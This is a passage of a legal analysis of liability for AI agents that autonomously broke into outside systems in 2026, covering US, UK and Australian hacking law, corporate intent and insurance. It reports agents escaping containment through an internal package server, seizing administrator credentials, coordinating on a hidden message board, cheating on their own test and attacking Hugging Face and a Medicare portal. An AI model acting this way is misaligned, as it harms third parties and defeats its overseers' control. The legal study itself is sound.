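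Automatic defences leave less time to catch such a mistake. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* points out that the confidence-building measures states have agreed on assume that a human intended whatever happened. A defensive system that hacks back within seconds could turn a machine's error into a problem for two governments before anyone has asked what happened.

A label marking an agent's traffic as harmless is unreliable, because attackers can add one too. The FBI warns that hostile traffic may carry words such as "authorized" and "security-scan". A cryptographic signature is harder to fake, but the agent's traffic no longer carries it once the agent moves to someone else's machine.

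The United States and Russia set up a hotline for cyber incidents in 2013, and the United Nations opened a global directory of government contacts in 2024. These channels work best when the person answering the phone knows what happened. If Australian officials had called their American counterparts on 19 June, the Americans could truthfully have denied all knowledge, but the denial alone would not have shown that they were telling the truth. A more useful arrangement would let the official who takes the call ask the major developers to check their logs for the victim's address and get an answer the same day.

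Prompt notice from the source is better still, since it doesn't depend on the victim noticing anything. AISI contained its agents within about an hour of the alert and told GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, before publishing its report. OpenAI's notice reached Australia almost twelve weeks after the Medicare intrusion and took another nine days to reach the country's National Cyber Security Coordinator, according to Information Age. The delay caused no international crisis, mainly because nobody in Australia had seen the intrusion and started looking for a culprit. Anger faded fairly quickly once the facts were out. The acting prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", and Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that within a week Albanese was calling OpenAI constructive.

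### When an insurance payment depends on a state

Attribution to a state can also decide whether a private victim gets paid, because insurance policies commonly exclude losses from war. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. It disabled about 40,000 computers at the American drug maker Merck, which put its losses at $1.4 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

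In *Merck v. Ace*, a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, holding that the war exclusion required some kind of military action and didn't apply to a cyberattack on an ordinary company through its accounting software, whoever was behind it. The insurers still contesting the claim settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear their appeal.

By then insurers had begun to change their policy wording. Lloyd's of London told its insurers that, from 31 March 2023, standalone cyber policies must exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a state's ability to function or defend itself. Policies also had to set out how to attribute an attack to a state. Model clauses from 2021 relied mainly on whether the government of the affected country had blamed another state. Revised versions from 2023 let the parties consider any reasonable evidence, including an official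 attribution.

Such a clause should pose little risk to Hugging Face or the companies that Anthropic's models broke into, because no state was involved. AISI's agents did belong to a state, but they did far too little damage for the clause to apply. A serious accident at a government laboratory would be a harder case. The model clauses apply when a state uses a computer system to disrupt or damage another, and an insured hospital could argue that the laboratory was using its system only to run a test. The insurer would reply that the agent was disrupting systems and the state was running the agent. Courts have not yet decided this question, but American courts usually read an ambiguous exclusion against the insurer that wrote it, and the insurer normally has to prove that the exclusion applies. Even so, the hospital would have to wait for payment while the two sides established whose agent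 it was.

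## Computer crime laws and the intent they require

Governments are more likely to be prosecutors than suspects in these disputes. Two weeks after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Schneier asked why the United States wasn't charging the company under its main hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Prosecutors had used the Act against Robert Morris, a student whose program crashed thousands of computers in 1988. Schneier pointed out that Morris's program was also an experiment that escaped the lab.

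Morris meant his program to get into other people's computers, and there is no sign that anybody at OpenAI meant that. This difference is probably decisive under the CFAA, even though one of the Act's offences covers reckless damage.

### Four offences and a civil claim

Berris (2020), in a report for the US Congress, counted seven categories of conduct that the CFAA prohibits, including extortion and trafficking in passwords. Four offences matter most for AI agents, one about obtaining information and three about damage. The table is based on the text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*.

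| Offence | What the person must intend | What needs less than intent | Usual maximum sentence, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2), obtaining information | Access without authorisation, or beyond it | Obtaining the information has no fault element of its own | 1 year, or 5 if the motive was financial gain or the information was worth over $5,000 |
| (a)(5)(A), intentional damage | Damage without authorisation | Sending the program or command must be "knowing" | 10 years |
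| (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Access without authorisation | Recklessness about the damage is enough | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C), damage and loss | Access without authorisation | The damage and loss need no fault at all | 1 year |

The longer sentences for intentional and reckless damage apply only if the intrusion also caused a listed harm, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year or damage to ten computers.

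"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring what it affected, so it would cover Hugging Face's cost of rebuilding machines.

Subsection (g) lets victims sue only for a violation of the Act, so they must prove the same state of mind as a prosecutor would, though to a lower standard of proof. Hugging Face could easily show $5,000 in losses, and it has two years from the intrusion or the discovery of the damage to sue, so until about July 2028. It would still have to show that somebody intentionally entered its systems without permission. Subsection (g) also does not allow claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. If Hugging Face's complaint is that OpenAI built or contained its models badly, it would do better with an ordinary negligence claim.

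### Recklessness about damage is not enough

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that developers could be held liable under the reckless damage offence. A prosecutor could argue that a company consciously disregards a known risk when it tells a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, turns off the model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to the internet.

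OpenAI's conduct might well meet that description, because the company resumed its hacking tests after two alerts had shown staff that agents were misbehaving inside its own network. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* counters that removing guardrails is standard practice for this kind of test and that OpenAI clearly meant to keep the models contained.

A prosecutor who won that argument would still have to prove intentional access without authorization, because the reckless damage offence applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, recklessly causes damage.

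Suppose a penetration tester finds a password to a drug company's server, logs in knowing that the server is off limits, and runs a scan that she suspects could crash it. If the server crashes, she has committed the reckless damage offence. If she had no reason to expect the crash, she has still committed the lesser offence of causing damage and loss. But if she honestly believed that the server belonged to her client, she has committed neither offence, however carelessly she ran the scan, because she never intended to enter a computer without permission. The same intent requirement protects a company whose agent gets into a server that nobody at the company meant it to enter.

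The intentional damage offence requires a prosecutor to prove that somebody intended the damage, but not that anyone accessed a computer. The lack of an access requirement seems to help in a case like Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, which outsiders' systems downloaded themselves. But intent would be hard to prove, because Anthropic thought its model wasn't sending the package anywhere.

Cohen and colleagues also advise companies to record why they removed each safeguard and what containment they relied on, since a documented risk analysis can be a good defence to a charge of recklessness. The record can also help the prosecution, because it proves the company was aware of the risk.

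### The Morris worm and the Porsche update

Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He released it from a machine at MIT to hide where it came from. It got into other computers by exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords.

Morris had tried to limit the damage. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, and if it did, installed another only one time in seven. But he badly underestimated how often the worm would check each computer. The copies piled up, and machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres.

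On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the court held that "intentionally" applied to the access, not the damage, and upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Congress has since rewritten the damage provisions, and the closest modern equivalent of his crime is causing damage and loss.

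OpenAI's position is helped a great deal by the fact that nobody there wanted the agents to enter any outsider's computer. That nobody there picked Hugging Face matters much less, because Morris was convicted even though he never chose his victims individually.

In a similar case, *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a car owner sued over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged his car's system. A federal court in Georgia found that he had adequately alleged intent, which allowed the claim to continue but didn't establish that Porsche had broken the law. Cohen and colleagues cite both cases in support of liability for AI developers. Yet Morris and Porsche each deliberately sent software into other people's computers, and were mistaken only about what it would do there.

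### Wilful blindness

People sometimes avoid learning a fact so that they can deny knowing it. American courts call this wilful blindness and treat it as knowledge.

The Supreme Court defined willful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A company in Hong Kong had copied a competitor's fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a defendant must believe there is a "high probability" that a fact is true and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so merely ignoring a known risk isn't enough.

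To apply this to OpenAI, a prosecutor would have to show that somebody there believed the agents were very probably attacking outsiders and deliberately avoided finding out. The published timeline doesn't support that. Staff investigated the alerts they received, and resuming the tests afterwards looks more like recklessness, or perhaps just bad judgement.

Wilful blindness is a substitute for knowledge, but most of the relevant offences require *intentional* access. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the offence of obtaining information, partly to protect people who open somebody else's files by mistake. A court might treat near-certainty as intent, but a defendant would have a good argument that Congress meant to require more.

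Repeating a small risk many times could make harm nearly certain, even if nobody avoided learning the facts. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A developer who repeated all those runs without fixing the setup should expect about six more. If the runs were independent, the chance of none would be about e⁻⁶, or 0.25%. The developer would be practically certain that some agent would break into somebody's computer, and the *Model Penal Code* defines knowledge of a result as roughly that level of certainty.

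The standard reply is that a construction firm that builds enough skyscrapers can be practically certain a worker will die, yet nobody accuses it of knowingly killing him. I think this reply is weaker here because skyscrapers can't be built without the risk, while Anthropic could have prevented the break-ins by disconnecting its machines from the internet.

### Using an innocent party

Someone who gets an innocent person to commit a crime is guilty of that crime. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum and called it medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had never planned for the five-year-old to do it.

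American federal law has a similar rule for anyone who "willfully causes" another person to do something that would be a crime if the first person did it directly. Lawyers can debate whether an AI agent counts as an innocent party or a tool. Wu favours the tool view in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, quoting an authoritative summary of American agency law that treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

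Either way, the doctrine attributes the agent's act to the user, but it can't supply an intent the user never had. The mother was guilty of murder because she intended to kill the baby. The doctrine would not have made her guilty if she had believed the bottle contained medicine.

### An order, a vague goal and a surprise

Alston & Bird divides autonomous hacking into three situations, according to what the user wanted and could have expected.

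In the simplest case, a stock trader orders an agent to break into a drug company's server and copy its unpublished trial results. He is guilty of obtaining information through unauthorised access, and faces up to five years in prison because he did it for money. This is true even if the agent gets in by a route he never imagined, such as using a password it found on a hospital's machine.

Anthropic also told its models to break into a company's systems, but the company was fictional. If Claude Opus 4.7 had found and hacked the intended machine, nobody would have committed a crime. Anthropic therefore had no criminal intent that a court could transfer to the real company with the same name.

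Now suppose the trader says only, "Get me the unpublished results by Friday." Alston & Bird suggests that courts may have to consider whether the break-in was a sufficiently foreseeable consequence of that instruction. Foreseeability alone shouldn't be enough. If a reasonable person would have foreseen the break-in but this trader didn't, he was careless, and the Act doesn't punish carelessness.

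His instruction is still useful evidence, because if there was no lawful way to get the results by Friday, a jury could infer that he wanted the agent to get them unlawfully. The inference would be stronger if he had been wilfully blind, for example if the agent had already brought him two sets of unpublished results, he suspected that it was using other people's passwords, and he turned off its log before asking for a third set.

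In the remaining situation, the user couldn't reasonably have foreseen the break-in. The university group, whose agent only had to summarise trial results, has committed none of the four offences. The Medicare case looks much the same on the published facts, unless somebody at OpenAI already knew that its research agents were getting into other people's systems.

The Hugging Face and AI Security Institute (AISI) cases are harder to classify. OpenAI tried to contain its agents but had warnings that they weren't obeying. No such warnings have been reported at AISI, but it put its agents online on purpose. In both cases, recklessness is easier to argue than intent.

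Intent can also arise while an agent is acting. If the university researcher discovers that her agent is inside a stranger's server and lets it continue, the access from that point is intentional. OpenAI and Anthropic both found out only after their agents' access had ended. Awkwardly, a company that watches its agents closely is more likely to acquire a guilty state of mind than one that doesn't watch them at all.

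### Amazon v. Perplexity

All this assumes that the company or user behind an agent is the one who "accesses" a computer. In August 2026 a federal appeals court had to decide whether that was the company or the user.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in AI agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant off its site and tried to block it. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, Perplexity got around the block by not sending the text that would have identified the software. Amazon sued in November 2025.

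On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company had used Facebook members' logins with their consent. The court held that the members' consent was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stay out. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the injunction about a week later, before it took effect.

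According to Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked at the appeal hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that Perplexity argued any intent belonged to the user, because the Assistant acted at the user's direction. The court didn't have to settle either point.

The court decided the appeal on 4 August by asking who had accessed Amazon's computers. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges held that "whoever" means a person or company. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one accessing the computers.

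That left Perplexity and the user. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* describes the technical details that decided between them:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
2. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
3. The browser on the user's own computer carries out the instructions and communicates with Amazon.

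Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. It therefore found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA or a similar California law, and that the injunction could not stand.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers guilty of helping Perplexity hack Amazon.

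McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but stresses that it is narrow. The court left open tort claims and the possibility that a company with more control over its agent could itself be the one gaining access. On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports Amazon's argument that the ruling weakens website owners' power to set terms for potentially destructive agents.

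### When no user asked for the access

The shopper in *Amazon v. Perplexity* wanted the Assistant to go to Amazon. Nobody asked an agent to go to Hugging Face.

The decision gives OpenAI little protection there, because OpenAI was running its own models in its own test and no outside user could have been the one gaining access. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". That description is much less convincing for agents that spent two and a half days attacking a company without human direction. Techdirt also concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic shouldn't take much comfort from the ruling, though it expects intent to remain an obstacle.

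In such cases, ownership of the computer that contacted the victim is a poor test of who gained access. Under that test, the Modal customer whose program the agents had taken over would have gained access to Hugging Face, even though that customer was also a victim.

Wu similarly objects that a rule based on location will soon be out of date, because many commercial agents now run on their provider's servers rather than the user's computer. He would instead ask whom the agent was acting for. An agent doing what its user asked would normally have the same permission to enter a site as its user, unless the provider was using the visit for its own purposes.

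Wu's test gives a sensible answer in the Hugging Face case, since the only errand was OpenAI's. It is less helpful in the university group's case. The agent was running the group's errand when it logged in to the drug company's server, but the group had no permission for the agent to share. Under Wu's test, the group would probably count as having gained access, and its defence would then be that it didn't do so intentionally.

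The court's decision helps identify a defendant but doesn't help prove intent. If the defendant were OpenAI, a prosecutor would also have to show how a company can intend something, which is a matter of corporate criminal law.

### The executive order and the missing prosecutions

On 2 June 2026, about two and a half weeks before the Medicare intrusion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and other criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. This includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that somebody then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

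A president can tell prosecutors which cases to pursue, but only Congress can change what the CFAA requires them to prove. The order covers people who access computers illegally, so it applies only if there is already an offence. It may make an investigation more likely, but Cohen and colleagues overstate what it can do when they write that companies testing agents with reduced guardrails may now face criminal and civil exposure that didn't exist a few months earlier.

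Nobody appears to have publicly brought criminal charges or a civil suit over any of the four cases. The Alabama subpoena to OpenAI comes closest. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in August that he had no plans to sue, though he feared attacks by agents whose creators aren't accountable for them. By then Meta had reported that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test, and had blamed a configuration error by Irregular, the testing firm involved in Anthropic's incidents.

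Lack of intent may not be the only reason nobody has been charged. Techdirt quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that the Justice Department might have been keener to bring charges if the models had come from a Chinese company or had disrupted critical infrastructure. That is speculation, but prosecutors have a lot of discretion, and they have used the CFAA in cases that look much less serious. Above the Law recalls Aaron Swartz, who faced 13 felony counts for downloading academic articles in bulk, though he did so on purpose.

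### Britain and Australia

British and Australian prosecutors would face much the same problem. Their laws also distinguish getting into a computer from damaging what is on it, and they accept recklessness as sufficient intent only for the damage itself.

| Law | Getting in | Causing damage |
|---|---|---|
| United States, CFAA | Intentional access without authorisation | Intended damage; or intentional unauthorised access plus reckless or faultless damage |
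| United Kingdom, Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Section 1: intent to secure access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | Section 3: knowledge that the act is unauthorised, plus intent or recklessness about impairing a computer or its data |
| Australia, Criminal Code | Section 478.1: intent to cause access to restricted data or its modification, and knowledge that this is unauthorised | Section 477.2: knowledge that a modification of data is unauthorised, plus recklessness about impairment |

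The British law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), doubts that OpenAI had the intent required by section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. It sees a possible gap in the law for people who recklessly or negligently release a dangerous system. Section 3 covers some reckless acts, but it doesn't close that gap because the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised.

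The British offence of unauthorised access doesn't require intent to access any particular computer, so someone who sends out an agent to break into whatever it can find is guilty even if they never learn who the victims were. This rule wouldn't make AISI guilty, because AISI wanted its agents to break into a simulated network and nothing else.

Australian law makes it easier to connect a company to what its agent did. Under the Criminal Code, a person "causes" unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, so an Australian court wouldn't need to decide whose computer sent the commands. OpenAI probably meets that test because it set the agent to work and gave it the means to reach the Medicare portal.

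The agent also created a small test file on the portal's server, and adding data counts as modification. But one small file probably couldn't impair anything. More importantly, OpenAI can't have known in June that a modification was unauthorised if it hadn't yet noticed the intrusion. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, writing about the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, likewise expects intent to be difficult to prove when a model acts on its own. It adds that evidence held in another country would be hard to collect.

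Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. The Australian government is considering changes to the criminal law, including an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". When a reporter asked whether the June intrusion would have broken the proposed laws, the prime minister didn't give a direct answer.

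## How a company can be guilty

Any criminal charge over the 2026 intrusions would probably name a company. A company has no mind with which to form an intention, so for more than a century courts and legislatures have treated some individual's state of mind as the company's. Countries differ on which individuals count for this purpose.

### One employee is enough

American federal courts take the broadest view. A 1903 statute made it a crime for railroads to charge favoured customers less than the published rate. Managers at the New York Central railroad secretly paid back part of the freight charge on shipments of sugar. The railroad argued that a conviction would punish innocent shareholders. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction and a fine of $108,000. Corporations by then handled most interstate trade, and the justices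 thought Congress couldn't control it effectively if companies were immune from punishment.

Courts have since applied the rule to federal crimes in general. The employee has to commit the crime while doing his job, and at least partly to benefit the company. The company can be guilty even if he is junior or disobeying orders. A purchasing agent at a Hilton hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a local association for attracting conventions. His managers had told him not to, and he said he did it because he disliked the supplier's representative. A federal appeals court upheld the company's conviction in *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972).

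### Only the people in charge

English law, by contrast, started by treating only the people who direct a company, such as its board and managing director, as the company itself. In *Tesco v. Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket had advertised washing powder at a reduced price, run out of the reduced packs, and charged a customer the full price for an ordinary one. The store manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if the mistake was the fault of "another person" and the company itself had taken proper care. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that defence, holding that the manager of one shop among hundreds was "another person".

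Where a company can be guilty only if someone senior enough in it is guilty, big companies are harder to convict than small ones, because the people at the top rarely commit the act themselves. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter case against the operator collapsed because prosecutors couldn't show that any one sufficiently senior person was guilty.

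Parliament widened the rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A company is now guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a "senior manager" commits it while acting within his authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it, so the head of a large research division might well qualify. The Act does not cover computer misuse, but the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, extends the rule to every offence. A British prosecutor would first have to check whether that extension was in force on the day of the intrusion.

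### Adding up what employees know

Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty, but several employees together do. A customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by handing a teller several cheques for smaller amounts. The bank didn't report these withdrawals, although the law required it to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. An appeals court approved this instruction in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). If employees' knowledge couldn't be combined, a company could stay ignorant by dividing up the work.

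Critics think later lawyers have read too much into the case. Hagemann and Grinstein (1997), in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge*, argued that it was about something closer to wilful blindness, since the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil fraud case, another appeals court refused to let a jury combine pieces of innocent knowledge into a finding that the company knew its claims were false.

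Combining employees' states of mind to establish a company's guilt works much better for knowledge than for intent. If two employees each know half of a fact, their combined knowledge may count as the company's knowledge of the whole fact, but two people's partial intentions to commit a burglary don't combine into a full intent to commit one.

### A culture of breaking the rules

Part 2.5 of Australia's Criminal Code is designed to find fault in the organisation itself. If an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, a court attributes that state of mind to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly" authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove authorisation or permission through the board or a high-ranking manager, much as in England. They can also prove that the company had a culture that encouraged or tolerated breaking the relevant law, or that it failed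 to maintain a culture that required obeying it. "Culture" includes any attitude, policy, rule or practice in the company or the part of it where the offence happened.

Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions, although in theory these offer the most promising rule for a large AI developer, where nobody senior may have looked at a particular run. A culture is difficult to prove beyond reasonable doubt, and companies nearly always have a written policy against crime.

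For crimes of negligence, the Code lets a court judge the company's conduct as a whole, even if no individual employee was negligent. Australia's main hacking offences aren't crimes of negligence, but Parliament could create an offence of negligent hacking.

### Officers who intended nothing

American courts can also convict executives of some offences without proof that they knew about them. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. Some of the drugs it shipped were mislabelled or below strength. The jury convicted Dotterweich but not the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, holding that a "responsible share" in the shipments was enough.

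The US Supreme Court explained the limits of an officer's criminal liability in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Food inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses, and later in another. Park said he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and hadn't done so. An officer who was powerless to do so would have a defence. Park was fined $250, but more recent defendants have received harsher sentences. Two executives of an Iowa egg producer each got three months in prison over a salmonella outbreak in 2010, without any finding that they had known the eggs were contaminated.

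These cases depended on a food and drug statute that makes shipping adulterated goods a crime regardless of intent. The US hacking statute requires intentional access, so an OpenAI executive couldn't be convicted under it merely for being in charge.

### Whether an AI agent can stand in for the human

| Rule | What it needs from a human | Whether an AI agent can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's fault (US federal law) | One employee, or other person acting for the company, who has the guilty mind | No, if courts go on treating programs as tools |
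| Directing minds and senior managers (UK) | The same, from someone near the top | No. The statute defines a senior manager as an individual |
| Pooled knowledge (some US courts) | Several employees who each know something | Only indirectly, when an employee reads its records |
| Corporate culture (Australia) | Managers or working practices that tolerate breaking the law | Only as evidence. If agents keep misbehaving and staff let them, that may show what the company tolerates |
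| Responsible officers (US) | An officer with the power to prevent the offence, who needs no guilty mind | Not needed, but the offence itself must require no intent |

In *United States v. Hilton Hotels*, a hotel company was convicted because its purchasing agent, acting out of resentment and against instructions, threatened a supplier. If a company gives his job to an AI agent, and the AI agent makes the same threat without being told to, there may be nobody whose intent a court can attribute to the company. A company could therefore reduce its risk of criminal liability by replacing people with software, without reducing the harm.

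To close this gap, the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and intending the decisions of its automated systems. He borrows from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In 1998 they imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of his mind because it does the job that memory does for other people. Diamantis argues that algorithms can play a similar part in how companies think.

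One advantage of treating the contents of a company's records as its knowledge is that the company would gain nothing by leaving them unread.

But Otto's notebook is part of his mind partly because he trusts it and acts on what he reads there. OpenAI was running the Hugging Face agents to test what they could do, and nobody at the company relied on their decision to attack Hugging Face, or even knew about it. The Medicare agent fits somewhat better, because OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, a job a company might otherwise give an employee. But nobody had delegated the decision to break into the portal.

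Treating an AI model as part of a company's extended mind could also excuse the company. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package because it had concluded that the internet it was using was fake. If the model's reasoning were part of Anthropic's mind, its mistake presumably would be too, and Anthropic could use that mistake as a defence.

The proposal is also hard on careful companies. If each agent's intent counted as the company's, one bad run in many thousands would make the company guilty of an intentional crime, whatever precautions it had taken. American law already lets one bad employee make a company guilty in this way, but critics of that rule are unlikely to want it extended to agents, because a developer can run so many of them.

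Diamantis instead proposed in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that a company should answer for an algorithm as it would for an employee if it has substantial control over the algorithm and derives substantial benefits from it. This avoids arguments about minds, at least for offences that don't require intent. OpenAI ran the Hugging Face agents on its own machines and could shut them down, so it had control in that sense, although they escaped the limits it had set. The benefit is less obvious because the agents were cheating on OpenAI's own test, which made the results useless to it.

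### What OpenAI's staff knew

For now, a prosecutor would have to look for fault among OpenAI's staff. The company's technical report contains other warnings besides the alerts of June and July.

The trouble began in May with ordinary training tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't download, because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to break through the internal server that supplied software packages. On 13 May, another agent looked for a missing file using a Hugging Face login that somebody had already exposed publicly. By 26 May, agents had got onto the internet through the package server.

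OpenAI reconstructed much of this afterwards, and a company can't have disregarded what nobody had seen. But according to the report, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of unauthorized internet access. That was more than three weeks before another agent got into the Medicare portal.

The next warning, on 27 June, reached different people. Responders investigating an alert worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the package server to post messages and to reach other machines. On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. By then agents had obtained administrator credentials for the server, and they kept using that access until 4 July, when their activity knocked the server offline.

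On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had taken administrator-level control. They took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. That day and the next, OpenAI removed a shared login from new research work, blocked the routes it knew about, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

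According to the report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. Yet the responders had identified it on 27 June, and another team had seen it in May.

The *Bank of New England* rule was designed for this kind of split. A prosecutor could pool the facts and argue that by 7 July the company knew its agents would break rules to finish a task, could get onto the internet, and had taken over a server. There is no sign that anyone had gone on to infer that the agents would attack somebody else's server, though it would have been a small inference. The pooled facts make a decent case that the company ran a serious risk, but they don't show that it intended to enter Hugging Face's systems.

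The broad American rule about employees doesn't help a prosecutor either. A junior engineer's criminal intent would be enough to convict OpenAI, but no engineer seems to have had any. Under the English approach, a prosecutor would also have to show that the people who let the run continue, or restarted the tests, were senior enough to make the company liable.

These warnings would be most useful to a prosecutor under Australia's culture provisions. The prosecutor could argue that OpenAI's research staff had a practice of letting agents continue after they went out of bounds, and that the Medicare intrusion in June resulted from that practice. The late May observation matters most because the later alerts came after the intrusion. OpenAI would reply that tolerating an agent's unauthorised use of the internet isn't the same as tolerating break-ins. It could add that the warning came from a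 different piece of research, and that responders acted the same day they found a serious compromise in July. On the published facts, OpenAI would probably win that argument. Further warnings before June would change this, especially if staff had seen agents entering outsiders' systems.

The leaders' ignorance would be a poor excuse under a rule like the one in *Park*. A food executive can't avoid liability by showing that his subordinates knew about a rat infestation and didn't tell him. But no American statute makes it a crime for an executive merely to fail to prevent unauthorised access. OpenAI's concession that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" is therefore more useful to someone suing for negligence than to a prosecutor.

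### Failure to prevent

British law avoids the directing-mind problem for bribery. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a commercial organisation commits an offence if a person "associated" with it bribes someone to win business or an advantage for it. An associated person is anyone who performs services for the organisation, such as an employee, a subsidiary or a sales agent abroad. Prosecutors don't have to show that any manager knew about the bribe. The company has a defence if it can prove that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

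A jury considered that defence in 2018, in a case against Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company whose former managing director had paid bribes to win office contracts. Skansen argued that a company of about 30 people working from one open-plan office didn't need elaborate rules. The jury convicted the company, even though it had general policies on honesty and clauses against bribery in its contracts.

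Since 1 September 2025, large organisations in Britain have faced a similar offence for fraud. It applies to those with at least two of the following: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets. The organisation is liable if an associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients, unless it proves that it had reasonable prevention procedures or that it was reasonable to have none.

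| | Failure to prevent bribery (UK) | Failure to prevent fraud (UK) | Failure to prevent harm by AI (Australia, suggested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could be guilty | Commercial organisations | Large organisations | Companies that develop AI models |
| What has to happen first | An associated person commits bribery | An associated person commits fraud | A model "engages in harmful conduct" |
| Intent of a manager | Not needed | Not needed | Apparently not needed |
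| What gets the company off | Adequate procedures | Reasonable procedures, or good reason to have none | Reasonable steps to prevent the harm |

These offences remove the need for a guilty manager, but somebody still has to commit the bribery or fraud. If Britain simply added hacking to the list, the new offence wouldn't cover any of the 2026 cases, because no person deliberately hacked anyone and an AI agent can't commit a crime.

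### Australia's proposal

Australia has had a failure-to-prevent offence for foreign bribery since 2024. In November 2026 its government accepted a recommendation to consider one for AI.

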